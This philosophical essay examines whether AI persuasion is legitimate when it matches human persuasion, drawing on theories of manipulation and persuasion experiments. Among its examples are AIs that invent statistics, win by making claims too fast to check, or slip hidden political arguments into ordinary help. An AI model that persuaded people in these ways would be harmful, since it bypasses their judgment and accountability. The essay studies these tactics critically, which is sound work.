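- Manipulation tricks her into a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief or guilt she has no reason to feel.
- Manipulation puts pressure on her that falls short of coercion, as nagging and emotional blackmail do.

Each account has trouble with some cases. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. This definition covers the chatbot that Velez and colleagues secretly instructed to argue about basic income, but not a teenager who openly nags her parents for a phone.

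All three accounts classify influence by its method, and none treats AI as a special case, which supports the third premise. But none uses the size of the shift as a criterion. If an AI and a person each move people by 10 points, the match doesn't show whether either of them manipulated anyone.

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) make a similar point in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*. They separate harms caused by the process of persuasion from harms caused by its outcome, and experiments that compare average shifts compare only outcomes. They also warn that rational and manipulative persuasion often occur together. A fitness coach might cite good evidence about exercise and shame a client about her body in the same conversation, so a single verdict on the whole conversation may be too crude.

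### Matching a fraudster

If an AI persuades retired people to put their savings into a fake investment fund exactly as often as a skilled fraudster does, the match shows only that the AI is as bad as the fraudster. A comparison with human persuasion can show that an AI's influence is legitimate only if the human's influence is legitimate. The comparison can't establish that, so the parity argument's second premise, that the shift would have been legitimate coming from a human, has to be true for independent reasons.

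A defender can reply that the AI should be compared with an honest person. But choosing an honest person requires some idea of what honest persuasion is, and anyone who has that idea could apply it to the AI directly, so the human comparison might seem unnecessary.

Comparing AI with human persuaders is still useful because people are often surer about particular cases than about general principles. Nearly everyone can tell a good doctor's advice from a swindler's pitch, even though philosophers haven't agreed on a definition of manipulation. Asking whether an AI behaved more like the doctor or the swindler lets people begin with cases they understand. The comparison also exposes prejudice, since someone who condemns an AI for doing what a good doctor does has to point to a difference between them.

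Another problem with the argument is that its conclusion can be false even if all three premises are true. Suppose an honest canvasser would move voters by 6 points with accurate figures, and an AI moves them by the same amount with invented ones. The canvasser would have produced the same shift, that shift would have been legitimate, and being an AI may be morally irrelevant in itself. But the AI's shift is still not legitimate, because it came from invented figures.

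To make the argument valid, the defender has to add that the AI and the human would have produced the shift in the same way in every respect that matters morally. Someone then has to decide which respects matter, and measuring attitudes can't settle that.

### "It would have happened anyway"

Another defense of AI persuasion is that it made no difference. If a canvasser would have convinced the voter the next day, perhaps nobody has reason to complain that a chatbot convinced her first.

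The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar defense of nudges, which are small changes in how someone presents a choice. Defenders say that some influence is unavoidable. For example, a cafeteria manager has to put some food at eye level. The entry responds with the example of Jones, who is riding a crowded subway train to a job interview. Passengers can't help bumping into one another, and Jones takes advantage of this to push a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. The unavoidable bumping doesn't excuse the push, and Jones would have no better excuse if the crowd had been about to force the rival out anyway.

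The defender is right that what would have happened otherwise matters for some purposes. If the voter would have changed her mind anyway, the chatbot didn't affect the election, and a regulator with little money might reasonably focus on other cases. But how much difference the chatbot made is a separate question from how it treated her, and she can still complain about the treatment. Someone who secretly reads a friend's diary has wronged the friend even if she was going to reveal everything in it the next day.

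This defense also requires a human who would really have come along, which a laboratory match can't establish.

### The same values with a different history

The philosopher Alfred Mele imagines two philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann works twelve hours every day and enjoys almost all of it. Beth is equally talented, but after years of careful thought she values many other things more than philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann. When persuasion fails, he has brainwashers secretly erase Beth's values and give her Ann's. Beth is surprised by her new enthusiasm, concludes that her old life had grown stale, and on reflection fully approves of the new one.

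Ann and Beth now have the same values, but it seems that only Ann's are really her own. Weimer (2009), in *Beyond History*, calls such pairs "psychological twins" and argues that only their histories can explain the difference. This is a problem for any argument based only on the views people end up with, because two people can reach the same view even if only one of them was led to it legitimately.

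Harry Frankfurt disagreed, holding that if a person is wholeheartedly behind a desire and it fits with the rest of his mind, then for his moral responsibility "it really does not matter how he got that way". Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, quotes this and responds with cases in which Frankfurt's view is hard to accept. In one, an exceptionally kind person, who worked hard to become so, receives the values of a ruthless killer overnight and acts on them the next morning.

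Mele's condition excludes certain histories but doesn't require any particular one, partly because Mele won't rule out that an imaginary being could come into existence with a full set of values and be responsible for her first action. Mele is writing about responsibility for actions, but a condition of this kind also seems sensible for influence. A value can be a person's own even if she first encountered it in a conversation with an AI, provided it didn't bypass her ability to assess it. Weimer reports that Mele treats a value as compelled if someone acquired it in a way that bypassed her control over her mental life and she is now practically unable to give it up.

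The example of Ann and Beth concerns values, while most of the experiments measured attitudes to policies, and no AI in the experiments did anything like what the brainwashers did to Beth. A defender of the parity argument can also compare shifts that came about in similar ways. If an AI and a canvasser use the same words and the voter thinks about those words in the same way, the histories of the two shifts differ only in who was speaking. The example is therefore a good reason to compare how shifts come about as well as their size, but it doesn't count against every comparison with a human.

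In John Christman's theory of autonomy, the person herself judges how her desires developed. *History and Personal Autonomy* (Mele 1993) quotes his original conditions, under which a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she didn't resist its development when she paid attention to it, or wouldn't have resisted had she paid attention. Her reflection must also be minimally rational and free of self-deception and inhibiting factors. In Christman's later version, she must not feel alienated from the desire after reflecting on an adequate description of how it arose.

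She doesn't have to be able to give up the desire. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Christman thinks some commitments define people so completely that it would be unrealistic to require an ability to reject them.

Researchers could turn this into an experiment by telling people how an AI changed their attitudes and then checking whether they keep the new ones. But a person's answer depends on what she thinks and values now. Weimer raises this difficulty for Christman's later theory, and it also arose with Bob and the conspiracy content. If Beth learned about the brainwashers, she would judge them by the values they gave her, and might be grateful to the dean.

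This objection matters much less for attitudes than for values. A voter who has moved 12 points on one housing policy can still judge what the AI did by all her other attitudes and values. But someone whose values have changed over years of talking to an AI companion has to use those changed values to judge the change. So the test works better for shifts in attitudes, which researchers have usually measured, than for changes in values, which people fear most.

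### Wronging people with good reasons

Mitchell and Douglas (2024) argue in *Wrongful Rational Persuasion Online* that even persuading someone with accurate information and sound arguments can wrong them. In their account, one person rationally persuades another when he gives her explicit reasons, intends her to change her attitude because she recognizes those reasons, and succeeds. The reasons have to be genuine, so an AI that invents statistics doesn't qualify.

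Mitchell and Douglas list five features that make influence at least partly wrong, though other considerations may outweigh them. The influence may:

- interfere with a person's autonomy
- lead her into a mistake
- treat her as less than an equal
- harm her
- come from someone who has no standing to exert it

In an example from Claudia Mills, a politician visits a neighborhood hit hard by a recession. He talks about creating jobs but doesn't tell the conservative voters there that he supports gay rights. All his reasons may be good, but the voters can still leave with a false picture of him. In a separate article, Mitchell argues that choosing who sees which arguments can mislead people even if the persuasion is entirely rational.

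Good reasons can also lead to harm when someone lacks an important fact. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a person who is persuaded to feed a child a nutritious meal and has no way of knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient.

Standing may matter especially for AI assistants. Mitchell and Douglas observe that it is more appropriate to urge one's spouse to exercise than to urge an acquaintance. Similarly, when someone is using a company's chatbot to fix a spreadsheet, the company has little standing to campaign for a tax policy through the chatbot. The user can change that by asking the chatbot for arguments about tax.

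The demand for equal treatment raises a different issue. Sarah Buss, whom Mitchell and Douglas quote, objects to manipulators because their relationship with the people they influence isn't reciprocal. An AI instructed to defend one position can change a listener's mind, but the listener can't change its instructions by arguing. The same is true of a canvasser who must follow a script.

These five wrongs make the second premise harder to satisfy, because it is no longer enough that the human persuader would have given good reasons. They don't undermine the third premise, because a person could commit all of them. Mitchell and Douglas argue that features of the online world make these wrongs more likely, more serious or more widespread. Marin (2024), in *Toxic Online Environments are what Makes Rational Persuasion Become Wrongful*, blames the environment itself. If Marin is right, an argument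 made at a kitchen table is a poor match for the same argument made online, even if a human makes both.

### Sincerity and answerability

The most direct challenge to the third premise is that a human speaker can mean what she says and an AI can't. McKenna develops this into his Sophistry Argument. People who try to persuade others have some "skin in the game", because they either believe what they are saying or have to look as if they do. McKenna assumes that an AI has no beliefs, so it has nothing to be sincere about. If asked, it will argue that eating meat is wrong, and then that eating meat is fine. He compares it to the Sophists of ancient Greece, who taught argument for money and whom he describes as arguers for hire.

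People's difficulty with arguing insincerely can protect listeners. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, people were bad at defending falsehoods they didn't believe, while GPT-5 never abandoned its side. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* adds that language models don't face the social, emotional and reputational consequences that usually discourage people from deceiving others.

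But people accept a lot of persuasion without knowing whether it is sincere. Readers of an anonymous pamphlet can't tell whether its author believes it, and a copywriter can advertise a car she would never buy. The eight Democratic consultants who wrote messages for Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues argued both for and against deportations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a stricter ideal from the political theorist Keith Dowding, under which persuaders may not appeal to reasons they don't accept themselves. Much ordinary advertising and campaigning would fail that standard. McKenna also points out that having a stake in the outcome sometimes leads people to lie.

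The pamphlet is a less convincing reply on answerability, by which I mean that listeners can find out who is behind a message, challenge it, and penalize deception. Anonymous authors often aren't answerable, which is a reason to be wary of anonymous pamphlets too. Advertisers usually are, because customers can complain to a named company or sue it.

The organization that deploys an AI can lose customers, votes and lawsuits, even though the AI itself can't be ashamed or lose a friend. McKenna suggests treating the organization as the persuader, since it has intentions and the AI doesn't. The organization can therefore be held accountable for the AI's persuasion if listeners know who deployed the AI and someone keeps a record of what it wrote. That takes some effort because, as El-Sayed and colleagues note, people don't review the vast number of conversations users have with AI.

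The third premise holds only in a narrow form. Being an AI isn't objectionable in itself, but AI persuaders often have features that are, such as a hidden sponsor or the ability to defend any falsehood easily. McKenna's main worry, that a few companies could come to dominate public argument, concerns the combined effect of many conversations and doesn't depend on any single one being illegitimate.

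### When an AI persuades more than a person could

The first premise fails for the unrestricted AI in Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' experiments, which moved people further than any human group did. That doesn't make its influence illegitimate. Suppose two doctors are equally honest, but one has read three studies of a treatment and the other has read thirty. The second may change more patients' minds because she can answer more of their questions, and nobody would want her to pretend she had read only three. An AI may likewise be more persuasive because it gives people more information, and the limits of human typing speed and memory have no special moral significance.

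An AI could also persuade more by making more things up. So if an AI shifts attitudes more than human persuaders do, that is a reason to look at how it produced the extra shift. McKenna (2025), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, similarly treats which strategies change attitudes and when the change is rational as separate questions.

A small shift can also look more harmless than it is. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, secret arguments moved people much less than one open conversation did. But if a company used both methods on its customers, many people would object more to the secret one, because the customers would never have had the chance to decide whether to listen.

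### An AI that wins by volume

A better assessment would look at how a shift came about. Three tests seem useful:

- Truth-sensitivity: the persuader would have been less successful if its claims had been false.
- Endorsement after disclosure: the person keeps her new attitude after learning how it came about.
- Openness to rebuttal: she and other people have a fair chance to answer the argument, both at the time and later.

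The unrestricted AI's lead over elite debaters is a good case to test them on, because it seems to have come largely from the number of claims the AI made. In a typical 14-minute conversation, the AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims, or one every 23 seconds.

No listener could check claims at that rate, and participants mostly didn't notice when claims were inaccurate. If the AI's persuasion is truth-sensitive, it's because the model tends to make true claims, not because listeners catch the false ones. Instructions can make the model more accurate, as Costello and colleagues showed by telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. But 37 true claims can still all favor the same side. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* gives selective use of facts as an example of persuasion that is neither clearly rational nor clearly manipulative.

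Researchers don't yet know why making more claims persuades people, and whether people would endorse the shift after disclosure may depend on the reason. If the extra claims give a listener useful evidence, she could learn exactly what the AI did and still be glad of the information. If she is only impressed by the number of claims, the AI is exploiting a mental shortcut, which comes close to El-Sayed and colleagues' definition of manipulation.

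Researchers could test this by adding true but trivial claims to some of the AI's messages. If those claims made the messages more persuasive, people would be responding to the number of claims. In a second experiment, researchers could explain the technique to participants afterward and ask them to rate the policy again. The debriefing in Costello and colleagues' conspiracy experiment doesn't show the effect of disclosure alone, because it also included a rebuttal of the false claims.

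The third test gives a mixed result. Participants could object at any point, though the AI's long, rapid replies may have made that harder. The conversation was also private, so nobody on the other side of the issue could respond to it. A participant who kept the transcript could show it to someone who disagrees, which would bring the conversation closer to what *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* calls "publicly interrogable argument".

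It also matters whether a person can later give up an attitude they have acquired. Weimer discusses Mele's example of Alice, an addiction specialist who decides after careful thought to make herself dependent on heroin for her research. She later decides to stop but can't. She acquired the desire freely, but she no longer controls whether she keeps it. Most of the AI's effect on policy attitudes had faded after ten months, so those attitudes at least don't seem to have become fixed.

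The size of the AI's lead over the debaters is therefore not enough to tell whether the lead is legitimate. If the AI's claims were accurate, its sponsor was known and there was a transcript, the conversation might be no worse than a good written briefing. A model that made inaccurate claims would fail the first test, even if the researchers slowed it down until it tied with the debaters. A human debater who made equally inaccurate claims would fail too.

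### Two readings of a null label effect

When an AI label makes no detectable difference to persuasion, as in Gallegos and colleagues' experiment with policy messages, people may be weighing the reasons and rightly not caring who wrote them. Or they may learn that an AI is trying to persuade them and be persuaded anyway, in which case disclosure doesn't protect them. Only the first interpretation is reassuring, but both predict the same result for a good argument.

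| | Good argument | Bad argument |
|---|---|---|
| **People weigh the reasons** | Persuasive under either label | Unpersuasive under either label |
| **Disclosure doesn't protect people** | Persuasive under either label | Persuasive under either label |

Gallegos and colleagues used only fact-checked messages full of evidence, so their result can't show whether the worrying or the reassuring interpretation is right. An experiment to test this would vary the quality of the argument as well as the label, and measure attitudes to the policy. The existing evidence on weak arguments is mixed. Landes and colleagues found that an AI's moral advice was about as persuasive without reasons as with good ones, which fits the worrying interpretation. But obviously bad reasons seemed to make the advice less persuasive, which fits the reassuring one.

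Telling people that they are talking to an AI may also be the wrong disclosure. A warning about ChatGPT's political bias made it less persuasive even to people who already knew they were talking to an AI. Some philosophers discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy think a hidden intention is what makes manipulation covert, since a person can know that someone is influencing her without knowing why. On that view, a useful disclosure would identify who deployed the AI and which side it was instructed to argue for.

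Disclosure isn't enough to make persuasion legitimate, because people can lie, nag and bully under their own names. It may still be necessary, even if it has no effect on what people end up believing. A surgeon has to explain the risks of an operation even if nearly every patient agrees to it anyway, because the decision belongs to the patient. The average effect of a label could also be zero even if some people would have ended the conversation had they known they were talking to an AI. If disclosing an AI doesn't make a campaign less persuasive, the campaign can't defend secrecy by saying that disclosure would stop people from listening to good arguments.

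## When each conversation matches but the total does not

An honest canvasser who talks a neighbor into supporting a housing policy has done nothing wrong, and the same may be true of an AI that has the same conversation. But one AI system could have that conversation with ten million people in a month. The canvassers in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers, so matching the AI would take about a thousand such careers. The parity argument's first premise, that a matched human channel would have produced the same shift, could therefore hold for each conversation but not for the total.

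### From one conversation to a population

The total depends, as in any campaign, on how many people engage and how far they move. A lasting shift also depends on how much of the effect survives:

population shift ≈ share of people reached × effect per contact × part of the effect that lasts

In the policy experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, roughly 15% of the AI's initial 12.9-point effect remained after about ten months. If an equally persuasive system talked once to a tenth of all adults, the average adult attitude would initially shift by about 1.3 points. Ten months later, the shift would be 0.10 × 12.9 × 0.15, or about 0.2 points.

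Conversations about candidates seem to have smaller effects. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes a 2024 experiment in which Americans talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that supported Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. On a 100-point scale, Trump voters moved about 2.3 points toward Harris, and Harris voters moved almost 4 points toward Trump. People who already agreed with the chatbot hardly moved. If half the electorate already agrees, a pro-Harris system that reached a tenth of voters would shift the average rating by only about 0.1 points, even before the effect faded. The conversations also rarely changed how people planned to vote.

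The share reached is the hardest number to estimate. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations with Claude from one week. About 5.75% of American conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues, 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and 0.01% included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for.

These are shares of conversations, not of people. If every user raised the subject equally often, someone who has ten conversations a week would have about a one-in-three chance of discussing an election at least once in eight weeks. But a few users probably account for many of these conversations, so the share of people reached would be lower.

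The formula also assumes one conversation per person. An assistant that people use every day could return to a subject many times, and nobody has measured whether the effects would add up. The effect per contact also needs a direction. If a chatbot persuades one user to support rent control and another to oppose it, two people have changed their minds but the average opinion hasn't changed.

### The cost of persuading one person

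Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, estimated both how much people change their minds and how much it costs to get them to listen. The first of their two experiments, in December 2024, had 5,198 participants. Some watched a three-minute video in which a teacher argued that undocumented immigrants should pay the lower college tuition that states charge residents. Others had a text conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued for the same policy. A control group watched an unrelated video.

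The table shows how much further than the control group each group moved, on a five-point scale of support for three related policies.

| | Right after | Five weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 0.363 | 0.206 |
| Video of a teacher | 0.349 | 0.196 |

Neither difference between the chatbot and the video is statistically significant. The p values imply that the chatbot's true advantage right after the conversation was between about −0.04 and 0.07 points, which is reasonably good evidence of a near tie with this particular video. More than half of each effect remained after five weeks, a much larger share than Hackenburg and colleagues found after ten months.

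The chatbot introduced itself to some participants as an AI and to others as a fellow participant. Right after the conversation, persuasion differed by 0.00 points between the two groups, with a standard error of 0.033. This rules out a label effect larger than about 18% of the shift, which makes the result more informative than most of the label-swap experiments on conversations. Five weeks later the difference was 0.018 points in favor of the supposed human, but the interval was wide enough to allow an advantage of nearly half the remaining effect.

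In the second experiment, 5,267 people either talked to the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet or watched a real campaign advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds. The issues were in-state tuition, transgender people's use of restrooms, and a higher minimum wage, which both the chatbot and the advertisement opposed. The share of people who supported the promoted position was almost identical in the two groups, but the advertisements did slightly better on the five-point scale (by 0.059 points, p = 0.018).

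To estimate costs, Chen and colleagues bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that invited people to talk to a chatbot. One campaign offered no payment, and another offered a dollar. They also calculated the cost of paying people on Prolific, an online survey panel. For comparison, they estimated the cost of showing the human video as a YouTube advertisement that viewers can't skip.

| Channel | Cost per contact | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per person persuaded |
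|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement without payment | $3.68 | 5 pp | $74 |
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 pp | $53 |
| Chatbot, survey panel | $2.39 | 5 pp | $48 |
| Human video on YouTube | $0.05 | 0.05 pp | $100 |

The last column is the cost per contact divided by the lasting effect. A "person persuaded" here means one more person who supports in-state tuition a month later, not one more vote in an election.

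The chatbot's apparent cost advantage in the table depends on discounting the video's effect but not the chatbot's. In the experiment, both raised support for in-state tuition by about 5 points after a month. Chen and colleagues then asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the video's effect would survive in the real world. The median answer was 14%, with a range from 1% to 60%. Chen and colleagues used the lowest answer, 1%, for the video and assumed that the chatbot would keep its full effect.

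If the video kept 14% of its effect, the experts' median estimate, it would cost about $7 per person persuaded. It would be cheaper than the cheapest chatbot as long as it kept more than about 2%. If the chatbot also kept only 14% of its effect, it would cost between $340 and $530 per person persuaded. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect, and note that people from the survey panel were more persuadable or more willing to engage than people who came through Meta.

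Their estimates are therefore generous to the chatbot, but they don't show that AI persuasion was cheaper than advertising. Newer models may have narrowed the gap. In a later experiment by members of the same group, chatbots were about 1.5 times as persuasive as a video of a human advocate, which would cut the chatbot's cost by about a third but still leave it above $7.

Low engagement also limited the scale. Of 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement offering a dollar, only 73 sent the chatbot at least two messages. Chen and colleagues estimate that showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would persuade about 57,000 of them, or 0.04%. The survey panel would run out after about 5,500.

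Running the chatbot cost about five cents per conversation, and nearly all the other spending went on recruiting people to talk to it. A campaign has to pay for that attention, but a company with a popular assistant already has it. If the company's conversations had the same 5-point lasting effect, it would pay about $1 per person persuaded. The actual cost would probably be higher, since users mostly come to talk about other things, and Velez and colleagues found that arguments hidden in everyday help had little effect. Still, the cost of attracting listeners protects the public much better from campaigns than from companies that own popular assistants.

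### Ten thousand persuaders or one

The total also depends on whether persuaders lean the same way. In an example with invented numbers, ten thousand advisers each talk about a housing policy with the same number of people. Nobody has told them to take a side, but each has a slight lean that pushes listeners for or against the policy. Across the whole pool the advisers were drawn from, the leans average zero, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points.

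Let n be the number of advisers, s the standard deviation of their leans, and r the correlation between any two advisers' leans. The variance of the average push is the sum of n individual variances and n(n − 1) covariances, divided by n²:

(n × s² + n(n − 1) × r × s²) / n² = s² × (r + (1 − r)/n)

The standard deviation of the average push is the square root of this, s × √(r + (1 − r)/n). With s = 2 and n = 10,000, it depends on r as follows:

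| Correlation between advisers | Spread of the average push |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent people) | 0.02 pp |
| 0.01 | 0.20 pp |
| 0.1 | 0.63 pp |
| 1 (copies of one model) | 2.00 pp |

Independent advisers who lean for the policy almost exactly cancel out those who lean against it, but if all 10,000 advisers are copies of one model, the whole audience moves by that model's lean. If leans follow a bell curve, the copies have about a one-in-three chance of moving public opinion by more than 2 points in either direction. With independent advisers, a shift of even 0.2 points would be practically impossible.

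Someone who talks to a randomly chosen adviser faces the same range of pushes whether the adviser is an AI or a human. An experiment that compares individual conversations could therefore find a perfect match, even though the AI's combined influence varies a hundred times as much.

Real people are not independent, because they read the same newspapers, belong to the same parties and repeat one another's arguments. The table shows that even a small correlation matters. With r = 0.1, ten thousand people vary about as much as ten independent ones. Real AI systems aren't perfectly correlated either, because a model's answers depend on the user's questions and the deployer's instructions. Competition between models can also reduce the spread. With four equally popular models, it would fall from 2 points to 1 if their leans were unrelated, but much less if they had all picked up similar leans in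 training.

The same reasoning applies to mistakes. Ten thousand people who misremember a statistic will probably get it wrong in different ways, and some will correct the others, but a model can give everyone the same wrong figure.

This calculation concerns unintended leans. When a campaign tells all its persuaders to argue for the same side, their effects add up whether the persuaders are people or copies of a model.

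### What could be wrong with the total

Citizens in a democracy have one vote each, and many people think they should also have a roughly equal opportunity to influence how others vote. Their actual influence can still differ. Few people object when a gifted speaker changes more minds than a dull one, because listeners chose to hear her and others were free to try. Limits on campaign spending reflect the worry that money could buy opportunities that most citizens will never have.

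A company that nudged millions of users toward its preferred housing policy would raise the same worry. Other citizens would have no comparable opportunity to influence so many people, and the company would have its audience because its product was useful, not because anyone respected its political judgment. The worry would remain even if each argument was accurate and each user was free to disagree.

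Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways highly persuasive AI could concentrate power. First, the governments, corporations and campaigns with the most money could afford the best systems and use them in place of professional persuaders. Second, the companies that build the models can decide which positions the models will argue for, which could concentrate power even if everyone had equal access. There is already some evidence that such decisions matter, since GPT-5.2 mostly refused when Costello and colleagues asked it to promote conspiracy theories, while other leading models complied. Most people would welcome that refusal, but a company could use the same control to stop its model from arguing for higher taxes on AI companies.

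Opposing views could also become harder to find. McKenna describes a "marketplace of arguments" in which people rely on one another, and on universities, think tanks and the media, to supply the main arguments on each side. A few companies could fill this marketplace with AI-written arguments, and ordinary people could not afford to build competing models. Even companies with good intentions might distort the balance, because they would promote conclusions that only they had judged to be true.

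McKenna connects this to John Stuart Mill's claim that someone who knows only her own side of a question understands little even of that. One person can get by without knowing the other side if someone else in her society does. If nobody does, people may repeat a correct view without being able to say why it is correct. McKenna is undecided about how likely this is, since it's unclear why access to an AI that can produce arguments would make people stop producing their own. Still, the idea explains how the total effect could be bad even if every listener heard a good argument, because other arguments would go unheard.

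Perhaps nobody is accountable for the combined effect of a chatbot's conversations. A user who complains that a chatbot misled her can point to a transcript. But if ten million users each received a fair answer that leaned slightly to one side, no single transcript would justify a complaint. Only someone who could compare many conversations would see the pattern, and usually only the company can do that.

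*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), Anthropic's description of how it wants its Claude models to behave, suggests three questions for judging whether an attempt to gain or use power is legitimate: is the process fair, is the power subject to meaningful checks such as courts and a free press, and does the actor operate openly? An AI that leaned slightly to one side in millions of private conversations could do badly on the last two even if nothing it wrote was false.

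### What Anthropic tells its own model

According to the constitution, Claude talks to so many people at once that nudging them toward its own views "could have an outsized effect on society compared with a single individual". Askell and Carlsmith therefore want Claude to favor approaches that help people weigh evidence for themselves, and to avoid making people overly dependent on AI or making their views more uniform. By default, Claude should give balanced information on political questions and not volunteer political opinions.

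This amounts to rejecting the parity argument for a system with a large audience. A person may tell her friends how she thinks they should vote, but Anthropic asks Claude to hold back from doing so because of how many people would hear it. That reason would apply equally to a person who could somehow talk to millions of people in private. So the constitution is consistent with the parity argument's third premise, that the difference between an AI source and a human source is not in itself morally relevant.

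The rule covers only Claude's own opinions, so Claude can still write a persuasive essay when a user asks for one. Businesses that build products on Claude can also change the default of political balance, within other restrictions. The constitution describes what Anthropic intends, and Anthropic acknowledges in it that training may not always achieve this. Outsiders would need to measure how the model actually leans. Anthropic's figures on election conversations cover what people talked about but don't measure how their opinions changed.

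### Old mass media, rivals and scarce attention

One reply is that it isn't new for a single source to address a large audience. Radio stations, newspapers and churches have long done so, and most people don't think every sermon or editorial is illegitimate. McKenna similarly compares concern about persuasive AI to existing concerns about the few technology companies that control much of what people see online.

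The comparison is fair, but mass influence may still need special rules. Many countries restrict who can own broadcasters or require some of them to be impartial because a broadcaster has more influence than a person talking to a neighbor. A broadcast is also easier to answer than a private conversation, since a rival can record it and rebut it the next day.

Another reply is that the other side can use AI too. Scientific American's *How AI Could Take Over Elections* describes Clogger, an imaginary system for changing votes, and predicts that if one American party used it, the other would probably have to respond with something similar. Two equally strong campaigns might cancel each other out. This is more plausible in a presidential election than on a question like how a city should regulate delivery robots, where one company may care a great deal and nobody has organized an opposition.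 Competition between campaigns also doesn't remove the influence of a company that supplies both.

Cheap persuasion could also spread power more widely. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, notes that American campaigns spent $1.9 billion on online advertising in the 2024 election cycle, and expects cheap chatbots to help poorer campaigns compete. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise think AI could help small charities and grassroots activists.

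McKenna's claim that few can afford to enter the marketplace of arguments is compatible with this, because McKenna means building a leading model and the think tank means using one. With AI, a tenants' group can now afford a skilled advocate it could never have hired, but it still has to pay for people's attention. At $53 per person persuaded, $5,000 would win over about 94 people, and a landlords' association using the same AI with a hundred times the money could win over a hundred times as many.

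Scarce attention is probably the best reason to doubt that campaign chatbots will soon sway whole populations. Hackenburg and colleagues observe that how many people see digital content varies far more than how persuasive it is, so reach can matter more than skill. Platforms may also require proof that a person runs each account, which would keep some AI persuaders out. These limits matter less for the assistants people already use every day. Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users grow to trust them and feel attached to them.

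### The right human match for a mass system

A single canvasser is the right comparison for a single conversation with an AI. Judging a whole AI system requires comparing it with a human organization that has similar reach and a similar degree of central control. Which organization is the best match depends on how the AI reaches people.

| AI system | Closest human channel | Main remaining difference |
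|---|---|---|
| Campaign chatbot | Paid canvassers with one script and the same budget | Canvassers can refuse, improvise or talk to the press |
| AI-written advertisements | Advertising campaign with the same audience | AI can produce many more versions |
| General-purpose assistant | National advice service whose staff all follow one employer's private guidance | No such service answers so many kinds of question |

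For a campaign chatbot, matching the budget makes more sense than matching the number of conversations, because a campaign has to choose how to spend its money. Chen and colleagues attempt this comparison in their cost estimates, although they used an advertisement as the human channel instead of canvassers. If the same money would have persuaded as many people through ordinary campaigning, the chatbot adds little to existing inequalities between rich and poor campaigns, although this doesn't make those inequalities fair.

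The comparison is much less reassuring for a general-purpose assistant. If most people in a country took their questions about health, work and money to one advice service, and its head office gave every adviser the same confidential guidance on housing policy, each conversation might be polite, accurate and helpful. Many people would still want the service to publish the guidance, let outsiders check for bias, and either stay neutral or present several sides. The parity argument implies that they should ask the same of an AI company with a similar audience.

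Researchers could compare some of these totals by randomly assigning whole towns, rather than individual voters, to an AI campaign, human canvassers with the same budget, or no campaign. The results would include what neighbors tell one another and how local opponents respond. This design would work for campaigns, but it would not detect a political lean in a popular assistant, because people in every town would already be using it. To detect one, researchers would have to ask many models the same political questions, or get a company to randomly vary its model's answers.
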